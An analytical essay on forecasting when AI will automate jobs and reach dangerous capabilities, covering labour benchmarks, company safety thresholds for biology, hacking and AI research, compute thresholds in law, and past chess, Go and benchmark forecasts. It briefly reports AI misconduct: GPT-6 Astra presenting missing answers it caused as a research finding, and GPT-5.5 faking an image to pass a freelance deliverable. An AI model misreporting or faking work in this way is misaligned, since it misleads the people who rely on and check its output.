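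### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has been testing models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same context as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help.

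The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye also warn that the models may have met mostly the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

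In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index. A forecaster who knew only the index would have expected them to do this job about equally well. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models met the contractor standard for analysing a data centre. The date when that task counts as automated therefore depends on which standard the employer applies. The models also rated their own output above better human work, which is a serious obstacle to replacing anyone who has to check what they produce.

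No model passed any task, but that result is slightly less striking than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the researchers keep removing tasks once models can do them, models will keep scoring zero even as AI takes over more of the work.

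Benchmarks built from professional work give very different results. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, uses tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied from their work. Other experts compared the models' answers with a professional's without knowing which was which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. The same model succeeded on 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

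The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the one a paid professional made, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Many of the projects require specialized graphical software, which probably explains part of the gap between this benchmark and GDPval. GDPval also gives the model a well-specified task with the relevant files attached, so it is closer to a test of full coverage than of replacement.

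Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports a score of 15.8% on the index for Fable 5, or 38 of 240 projects. The best agent at the benchmark's launch in October 2025 scored 2.5%, or 6 projects. A logistic curve through these two points, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 50% around March 2027 and 90% around the end of that year. Two points near the bottom of the curve are a very poor basis for a forecast, and even a much better fit would only predict when agents will reach those scores on these 240 projects.

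The grading method matters as much as the fit. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and tuned it to match human ratings of earlier models. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.25%. A forecaster relying on the judge would have given GPT-5.5 a higher success rate than Fable 5 actually achieved. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and detecting the fake required opening the 3D model and inspecting it.

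### What an attempt costs

A client can try the AI first and hire a person only if it fails. If an attempt costs $c$, checking the result costs $k$, and a person charges $w$, this saves money when the chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{c + k}{w}$$

The average project on the index is worth $600, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each. If it spent the full amount and checking were free, it would need to succeed on 25% of projects to break even, and it succeeded on fewer. If checking each project took $50 of somebody's time, it would need to succeed on 33%. Most projects didn't reach the $150 limit, so the true break-even rate is lower. A client could also send the AI only the projects it is likely to complete.

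AI can be worth using long before it is reliable if failures in the job are easy to spot. A capable model can also be too expensive for a job. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. They criticize GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy, because they expect the most capable models to matter in a few expensive fields, such as chip design and finance.

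### The length of the work is a poor guide

On the Remote Labor Index, the models' success rate does not fall as projects get longer, so we can't predict when these jobs will be automated by comparing the time horizon with how long their projects take people. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

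Even within software, the horizon depends heavily on how easily a model can check its work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from early 2026, estimates that the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas is about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. It estimates that the horizon on tasks drawn at random from AI companies' internal work is two or three times shorter. By these ratios, Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite, would have a horizon of about six working weeks on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on the internal ones.

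The proposed explanation is that an AI can write a set of tests and keep revising its program until the tests pass. A bad decision then slows the work but rarely ruins the result. In the author's own trials, AI systems did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. On a research task where good ideas mattered more, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress.

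The factor of 20 is one person's estimate, and the author considers a factor above 100 plausible. The estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and the author thinks the horizon at 90% reliability is far shorter, perhaps hours or days. But if the estimate is roughly right, easily checked and ordinary internal tasks differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or about 20 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Most jobs contain both kinds of task, so the dates when AI can do each kind could plausibly be a year or two apart.

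### Hiring on a freelance market

Clients make a new hiring decision for each freelance project, so an end to hiring should show up early in freelance work. A UCLA working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. Clients also gave less weight to education, work history and ratings, and more to price. But they were still hiring people in the most exposed categories.

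Demand has grown for other work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies benefit from that finding, but it is compatible with a fall in demand in the exposed categories.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. He went directly from a forecast about performance to advice about hiring.

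The forecast did fairly well on narrow tests within Hinton's five years. In 2017 a Stanford team built CheXNet to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. On 420 test images it scored 0.435 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, against an average of 0.387 for four radiologists. In 2020 a Google team reported in *Nature* that its system for finding breast cancer outperformed all six radiologists in a comparison on 500 mammograms.

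Radiologist employment rose instead. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa found in the magazine *Works in Progress* the same year that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions. Average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% from 2015. By then regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology.

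Each product typically looks for one or a few conditions in one kind of scan, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong. Mousa also cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI had done all the image reading without taking any of the radiologists' time, each radiologist could have handled about 1.6 times as many scans ($1/0.64$). Whether hospitals would then have needed fewer radiologists depends on how many more scans doctors would have ordered.

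Hinton told the Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his forecast, but it doesn't justify his advice. A performance trend can help date when AI will be able to do a task, if the test resembles the task and applies the employer's standard. With enough such tasks, it can also give a rough date for when AI will be able to do every task in the job. To date affordable replacement, a forecaster also needs prices, the cost of checking and some evidence that one system can combine the tasks. The trend is very weak evidence about hiring, which can rise or fall while AI improves at the same pace. A medical student choosing a specialty in 2016 needed to know how many radiologists hospitals would want in 2025, which depended only in small part on error rates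 on X-rays.

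## When a dangerous capability counts as reached

The company that built a model mostly decides when it has reached a dangerous capability. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks that describe the capabilities that would oblige them to add stronger safeguards. Anyone dating the arrival of such a capability has to start from these descriptions, because they are the closest thing to an agreed $E^*$.

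### Thresholds written in words

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use for their capability thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help "to 'novice' actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds for automated AI research if it produces a new generation of models "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and keeps this up for several months.

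The research threshold contains a number, so a forecaster can at least compare it with a trend. To place the biological threshold on a chart, a forecaster must first decide how much help is meaningful. Google DeepMind's version refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which requires a similar judgment.

Companies have some good reasons for defining thresholds in words rather than scores. They can't ask novices to build a weapon and count the successes, so they test models on substitute tasks, and models soon get nearly everything right. By 2025, new models were all scoring about the same on OpenAI's long written questions about biological threats. If a company had used a score on those questions as its threshold, models would have crossed it whether or not they could help anyone in a laboratory.

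But a company can also reinterpret a threshold's wording. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1, and a higher one for novel weapons, called CB-2. In April 2026 it wrote that, on a literal reading of CB-2, many models already gave "significant help" with novel weapons, but that this reading didn't match the risks the policy was about. By August it had changed the wording. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and leaves out other routes to a novel weapon. He expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the danger is obvious. That may produce sensible decisions, but it means $E^*$ can move after someone has made a forecast.

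*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without a measurable definition. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

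The criteria build on an earlier proposal by one of the graders, so other graders might have given higher grades. The graders also assessed documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. The vagueness still matters legally, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a broken promise to act on "severe" risks is hard to prove.

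### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues, writing in July 2026, propose common minimum thresholds for all companies. For hacking and biological weapons they start from the expected harm of each type of attack,

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ the harm done by a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this quantity with and without AI. They then multiply it by a factor for how the company releases the model, which is 1 for public access over the internet and smaller if only vetted customers can use it.

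For hacking, they take $500 billion a year as the worldwide cost of cybercrime and estimate that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model of April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year. California's law counts a single incident with more than $1 billion of damage as a catastrophe. To keep the added yearly cost to $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The dollar figures are unreliable because most of the inputs are guesses, as they acknowledge, and they assume that defenders get no help from AI. The comparison is more useful for showing that the same model can be over the threshold when anyone can buy access and under it when only its developer's staff can use it.

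The proposed thresholds for hacking are based on a test on a simulated corporate network, not on dollars. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and a model crosses the lowest threshold when it can complete all of them at a rate above zero with a budget of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
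| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The crossing may have come before the roughly two-month window this suggests. A model that succeeds 26% of the time has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row, so Opus 4.6 may already have been over the threshold. Success also rises with the token budget, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

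OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for hacking and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same test but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for hacking.

The method does not produce a threshold for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that $N$ is effectively zero, nobody has observed $P$ for a complete attack, and $h$ is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no record of past attacks to check their estimates against. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the evidence required to set a threshold, mainly estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest practical stages.

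For AI research, they define the threshold by the speed of progress instead of harm. A model reaches it if a company's score on Epoch AI's capability index rises at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months. They chose this definition because it roughly reconciles two existing policies. Anthropic's threshold is twice the usual pace, which over a year gives $(2-1) \times 12 = 12$ months of extra progress. OpenAI's is five times the usual pace, which gives the same amount in three months, since $(5-1) \times 3 = 12$.

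On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best score rose 16 points in the 134 days from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. That is 2.7 times its earlier pace, so Mythos Preview doesn't cross the threshold. But a company that kept up three times its normal pace for a year would never trigger the rule, even though it would gain 24 months of extra progress, twice the amount that counts as alarming under the rule.

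### Declared crossings

So far, companies have treated thresholds as reached as a precaution, without confirming that a model had crossed them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, the company had been unable to rule out that the model gave dangerous help. Anthropic later called this a "precautionary decision". OpenAI took the same precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. In August it treated GPT-5 as High in biology while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High.

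In each case the company couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, which is different from showing that it was above. The crossing date therefore lies between the last clear negative result and the first clear positive one.

That interval can be long. In February 2025, Anthropic judged its leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be below the threshold for known weapons. In April 2026, it still found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 was above it. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesize a known weapon.

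If that was the first clear positive, Claude models crossed the threshold at some point in those 18 months. Over the same period, they gained about 30 points on Anthropic's capability index, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index. More frequent testing would hardly have helped, because Anthropic tested many models in between. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic returned to the more cautious wording that it "treats" the model as having this ability.

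Every model assessed so far has been judged below the threshold for novel weapons, with varying confidence. In June 2026 Anthropic described the decision on Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. It placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty". It also placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold, because that model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 from reaching it.

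Anthropic reached the same conclusion in November about Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards for approved users. Part of the evidence came from teams using it on difficult scientific projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

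Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the verdict but fairly asks what higher number would have changed it. The time saved rose by almost 80% in the seven weeks between the two models. A forecaster could extend that series, but Anthropic hasn't said how many days saved would reach the threshold.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a step change in advance, and the case for Opus 5.5 shows why that doubt is reasonable. Anthropic argued that the model still had certain weaknesses. Such an argument doesn't measure how close a model is to overcoming them, so it can hold for several models in a row and then fail for the next.

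Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI. When it released Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no such doubling and said that outside testing was consistent with this. METR did that testing with ten business days of access to the model, but METR (2026) stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

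In November Anthropic again decided that it had not crossed the threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI research, and Mowshowitz objected. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, let alone when.

### Test scores and laboratory work

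Models outscored human experts on some biology tests well before anyone showed that they help people do biology. In Anterola and colleagues' survey, the best models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to give practical help with laboratory problems. Expert virologists average about 22%.

Anthropic's trials are closer to real work, because they compare the laboratory protocols that people write with and without AI. People scored 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, which is just under the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results were reported without error margins, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may not be meaningful.

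The best evidence on novices comes from an experiment in a real laboratory, which Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not significantly.

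High test scores and a null result can both be correct. A laboratory project is another chain of steps that must all succeed, and AI mainly helps with the steps that need information. Suppose 80% of novices with only the internet make a workable plan, and 5% of those then succeed in the lab, so 4% finish overall. If AI gives everyone a workable plan but doesn't improve their lab skills, 5% finish. Among 77 people, that is about four successes instead of three, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect.

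A test question also describes the problem, whereas a novice has to notice that a cell culture looks wrong before asking about it.

The null result is limited evidence of safety. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the completion rate, the trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference. The models it tested are also now more than a year old. Anterola and colleagues expect the practical barriers to fall as laboratories automate, and mention AI systems that guide a person's work through smart glasses. The trial's result is therefore not clear enough to narrow the interval for known weapons.

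### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have tried to avoid these difficulties by basing the threshold on training compute, which grows smoothly. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

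Regulators can apply a compute threshold without settling the arguments above. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, so the duties can begin before the model exists. Two inspectors with the same records will calculate nearly the same number, though they could disagree about whether a model's help is "meaningful". Training runs above the threshold are also expensive, so the rules mostly spare universities and small companies. Compute thresholds work best as a filter for deciding which models deserve closer examination. The EU can change its threshold.

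Compute is a much weaker stand-in for danger. No evidence shows that a dangerous ability appears at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer in 2026 needs only 1/27 of the FLOP it took in 2023 to train an equally capable model. The models that fall below a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable over time. Developers can also add abilities by changing post-training, as the models with equal loss showed.

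A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models because developers keep using more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided that share among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
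|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

(They chose 10^26 because a US export rule used it, but the count is relevant to California's line too. Not every model they count would fall under either law, since some developers may never offer theirs in Europe or California.)

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would cover a steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. That would make a regulator's workload easier to plan, but it would exempt a dangerous model as soon as somebody trained another model more than ten times as large.

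The forecast for 10^26 may also be too high, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that, according to Sam McCandlish. If so, California's threshold doesn't cover some of the models that Anthropic treats as able to help a novice make a known weapon.

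## Past attempts to date AI milestones from trends

If the objection is right, trend forecasts should have done well when the milestone was a value of the extrapolated quantity, and badly when the forecaster had to guess how that quantity relates to the milestone. We can check this only roughly, because only about ten old forecasts have come due, and people remember most of them for being strikingly right or wrong.

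### Chess

Chess players have Elo ratings, which depend only on their results. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect to score a share

$$S = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the points in a long match, or 76% if $d$ is 200. The programs' ratings are on the same scale as the world champion's, so premise 3 doesn't apply.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, as Norvig (2011) recalls in *The Machine Age*. This was the first famous forecast, and Simon did not base it on ratings. Programmers first got a machine to follow the rules of chess in 1958, according to Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*.

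David Levy, an expert on computer chess, extrapolated from chess programs' ratings between 1967 and 1985 and predicted that they would reach the world champion's level in 1994. According to *Kurzweil Says It's Just a Matter of Time* (2002), Ray Kurzweil noticed in the late 1980s that programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human rating hardly moved, and he predicted that programs would overtake the best human in 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, three years after Levy's date and one year before Kurzweil's.

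Kurzweil's slope also fits the longer history. A chart in Moravec's *Robot* (1998) rises from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or 46 points a year.

Levy's date comes from a newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), which also reports a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 computer championship. Their median guess, about 2000, was no further off than the date from Levy's graph. Levy's own answer was 2014, twenty years later than his extrapolation.

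Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, predicted 2000 in the survey but had moved his forecast to 2010–2020 by 1993. He had spent years on programs' inability to tell whether an isolated passed pawn would win the game or be lost. Deep Blue won in 1997. Hyatt knew far more about chess programs than most people who might have extrapolated from their ratings, but his detailed knowledge seems to have made his forecast worse.

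Another participant, Steven Edwards, had bet $50 in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 before the end of 1990. He won with about a year to spare, then went double or nothing on a program reaching world-champion level by the end of 1995. He lost the second bet because Deep Blue reached that level about 17 months after the deadline, so someone relying on a trend accurate to within a couple of years can still lose a bet with a fixed date.

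### From computing speed to a chess rating

Hsu and colleagues built Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, and they forecast from hardware instead of past ratings. Programmers had found that each extra ply (a move by one side) of search added about 200 rating points. With good pruning, each ply meant examining about six times as many positions. The next machine would be 1,000 times faster, so the gain would be

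$$200 \times \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 6} \approx 770 \text{ points}$$

They rounded this to 800, projected a rating of 3400, about 500 above Kasparov's record, and predicted victory "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov replied that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

Deep Blue took five years longer than that. In 1997 it examined 200 million positions a second, according to Schaeffer (2001) in *A Gamut of Games*, instead of the planned billion. By the same formula, it should still have been over 300 rating points stronger than Kasparov. It beat him 3½ to 2½, the expected score for an advantage of about 60 points, although six games are far too few to measure a rating.

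The rating gain from each doubling of speed was also changing. Hsu and colleagues' figures imply a gain of 77 points. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) estimates closer to 30 points by 2014, down from 50 ten years earlier. At 30 points a doubling, the planned machine would only have matched Kasparov.

Extrapolating the rating trend alone would have given the team a better forecast. Deep Thought had a rating of 2552 in 1990, about 350 points below Kasparov's record. At 45 points a year, closing that gap would take just under eight years, which gives early 1998.

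Even in chess, the date when programs passed humans depends on the measure used. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning one match did not show that Deep Blue had a higher rating than Kasparov. The Swedish Chess Computer Association tested programs on ordinary computers, so its rating list leaves out special machines like Deep Blue. On that list, a program first passed the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 and Kasparov stood at 2851. By that standard, Kurzweil's date was eight years too early.

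The compute needed to play chess at a given strength fell in the meantime. Tueschen (2003), in *Ray Kurzweil is incompetent for computer chess*, quotes Kurzweil's estimate that Deep Fritz, which drew a match with the world champion in 2002, played at about Deep Blue's level with 1.3% of its computation. That is a 77-fold reduction in five years. Tueschen disputes Kurzweil's expertise, and the two machines never played each other, so the estimate is rough. But a forecaster who had set the threshold at Deep Blue's speed would have expected Deep Fritz to be much weaker than it was.

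### Go

Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating every human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). The early record is poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no proper ratings.

Forecasts of when Go programs would overtake the best human players varied widely, even in the last few years before it happened. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and predicted it would happen in about four years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs, guessed in 2014 that it would take perhaps ten years. Early in 2015 the computer poker researcher Michael Bowling said it would take five years at most. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, so Yamashita's extrapolation was about a year off.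 But progress had slowed after 2011, and repeating the extrapolation in 2015 would probably have given a later, less accurate date.

People still disagree about whether AlphaGo was on trend. Yudkowsky said in January 2016 that it was at least a decade ahead. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that Go programs had earlier been improving by about one stone a year. (A stone is a step in playing strength, which DeepMind equates with 230 Elo points.) By his account, the first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, and one of those stones came from more computing power during play. It was still one or two stones weaker than the best humans. At a stone a year from 2012, programs would have caught up with the best humans in about 2018, two years after the match with Lee.

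Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked a measure in hindsight to make the Go result seem predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014. This answers Yudkowsky's suspicion, but the choice of scale is still a problem for trend forecasts. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) explains that linear growth in Elo is equivalent to exponential growth in a player's odds of winning, so the same progress can look steady on one chart and explosive on another.

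Progress after the crossing departed much further from the trend. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's later systems gained another eight stones or so in about two years, which would have taken eight years at the old pace. He first estimated that the best of them was five or six years ahead of schedule, then revised this to about ten after redoing the calculation in Elo points. The trend predicted the date of the crossing to within two years, but it would have badly underestimated how strong programs would be in 2017.

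New methods and more spending both contributed. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists a new kind of tree search from 2006, neural networks from late 2014, cheaper processors, and large companies' spending from about 2016. Christiano thinks this spending explains a lot, because hardly anyone had invested in Go before. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), another transcript from that autumn, he says he forecasts by looking at how well something works now and how fast it is improving. He expects this to work in fields where many people are already making slow progress, but allows for jumps in neglected ones. Yudkowsky replies that the research leading to general AI might be such a neglected field.

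### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and about 52% for June 2025.

Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the best score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022 was 50.3%, which meant models had made nearly four years of expected progress in one. The score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, was 67.5% against a forecast of 57.1%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. However, progress was slower than forecast on a test of whether image classifiers can cope with deliberately altered pictures.

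Steinhardt's thresholds were scores, so like Kasparov's rating they were on the scale being measured. But unlike the chess forecasters, the forecasters in his contest had almost no past results to extrapolate from. Researchers had tested little more than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on MATH, and both scored near the bottom of the scale, where a fitted curve can't determine how steeply scores will rise. The jump in scores came from Minerva, a Google model trained on a large amount of mathematical text.

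Forecasts improved once models' benchmark scores were in the middle of the range. In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly close to his median. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. When Steinhardt reviewed his reasoning, he found he had forgotten that bigger models are usually also trained on more data.

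Other forecasters had access to the same scores but predicted much less accurately. In a separate tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records on general questions) first gave a 95% chance that the MATH score would be at or below 55% in 2024. The score passed 55% a year early. Some may not have heard of Minerva when they answered, and they later raised their forecasts.

The score also depended on whether the model could run code. A commenter on Steinhardt's post noted that GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH in August 2023 when it could. Steinhardt's question excluded calculators, since many of the problems become easy for anyone who can try a thousand cases.

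In a larger survey on 2025, forecasters again erred in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that models improved faster than the average forecast on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Jonas Vollmer, who finished 10th of 413, did worst on SWE-bench Verified, where he overestimated progress.

### Olympiad gold

The olympiad bet was on a gold medal, which requires a certain number of points, but in 2022 there were no AI scores to extrapolate from. Christiano also gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem on any paper from 2022 to 2025. He lost the bet when models won gold in 2025, but they did not solve the hardest problem, so their result did not refute his forecast about it.

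In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out in advance that winning gold could depend heavily on the year's problems. Five of the problems on the 2015 exam were of types that suit machines, so a specialized program might have scored 35 points while being far from able to solve the sixth.

The models that won gold in 2025 also scored exactly 35, but they were not the kind of specialized program that most of the 2022 discussion had been about. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who credited a general method rather than a "narrow, task-specific methodology".

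By mid-2024, forecasters had a result to extrapolate from. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* reports that Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A forecaster could have seen then that a gold medal was one problem away, but this useful warning came only about a year ahead.

Before the contest, Christiano calculated that an AI winning gold would be one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor ($\log_2 (0.16/0.08) = 1$), and that an AI failing to win gold would be about an eighth of a bit in his own. By that measure, it would take several more such results to settle which of them forecasts better.

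### Forecasts from the brain's computing power

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* separates Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of computing power from his forecast of human-level AI. Moravec used what scientists knew about the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He then extended the trend in computing power and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008, close to his date, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

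Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec says that two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only seven years. That is correct if computing power grows by three orders of magnitude a decade. But in 1999, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Moravec moved his predicted date from 2010 to 2040. A higher threshold could explain the whole change only if he had raised it by nine orders of magnitude. He probably also changed his mind about what kind of computer would be needed and how long the programming would take, and a margin of error on the brain's speed doesn't account for either change.

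Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each forecast around 2000 that general AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Kurzweil's books from 1999 and 2005 gave 2029 as the date for human-level intelligence, and his publisher still presents it as his forecast in *The Singularity is Nearer*. According to a summary of *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, the 1990 book with the chess forecast, he had expected a machine to pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a person's) between 2020 and 2070. By 1999 he had narrowed that fifty-year range to a single year, though nobody had observed the threshold in the meantime.

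A reviewer of the 1999 book in The New York Review of Books asked why more computing power should automatically produce more intelligence. According to the reviewer, Kurzweil thought that intelligence was a matter of combining the right formulas and applying them. Someone would still have to find those formulas, which is the second of Yudkowsky's three factors and the only one that has no graph.

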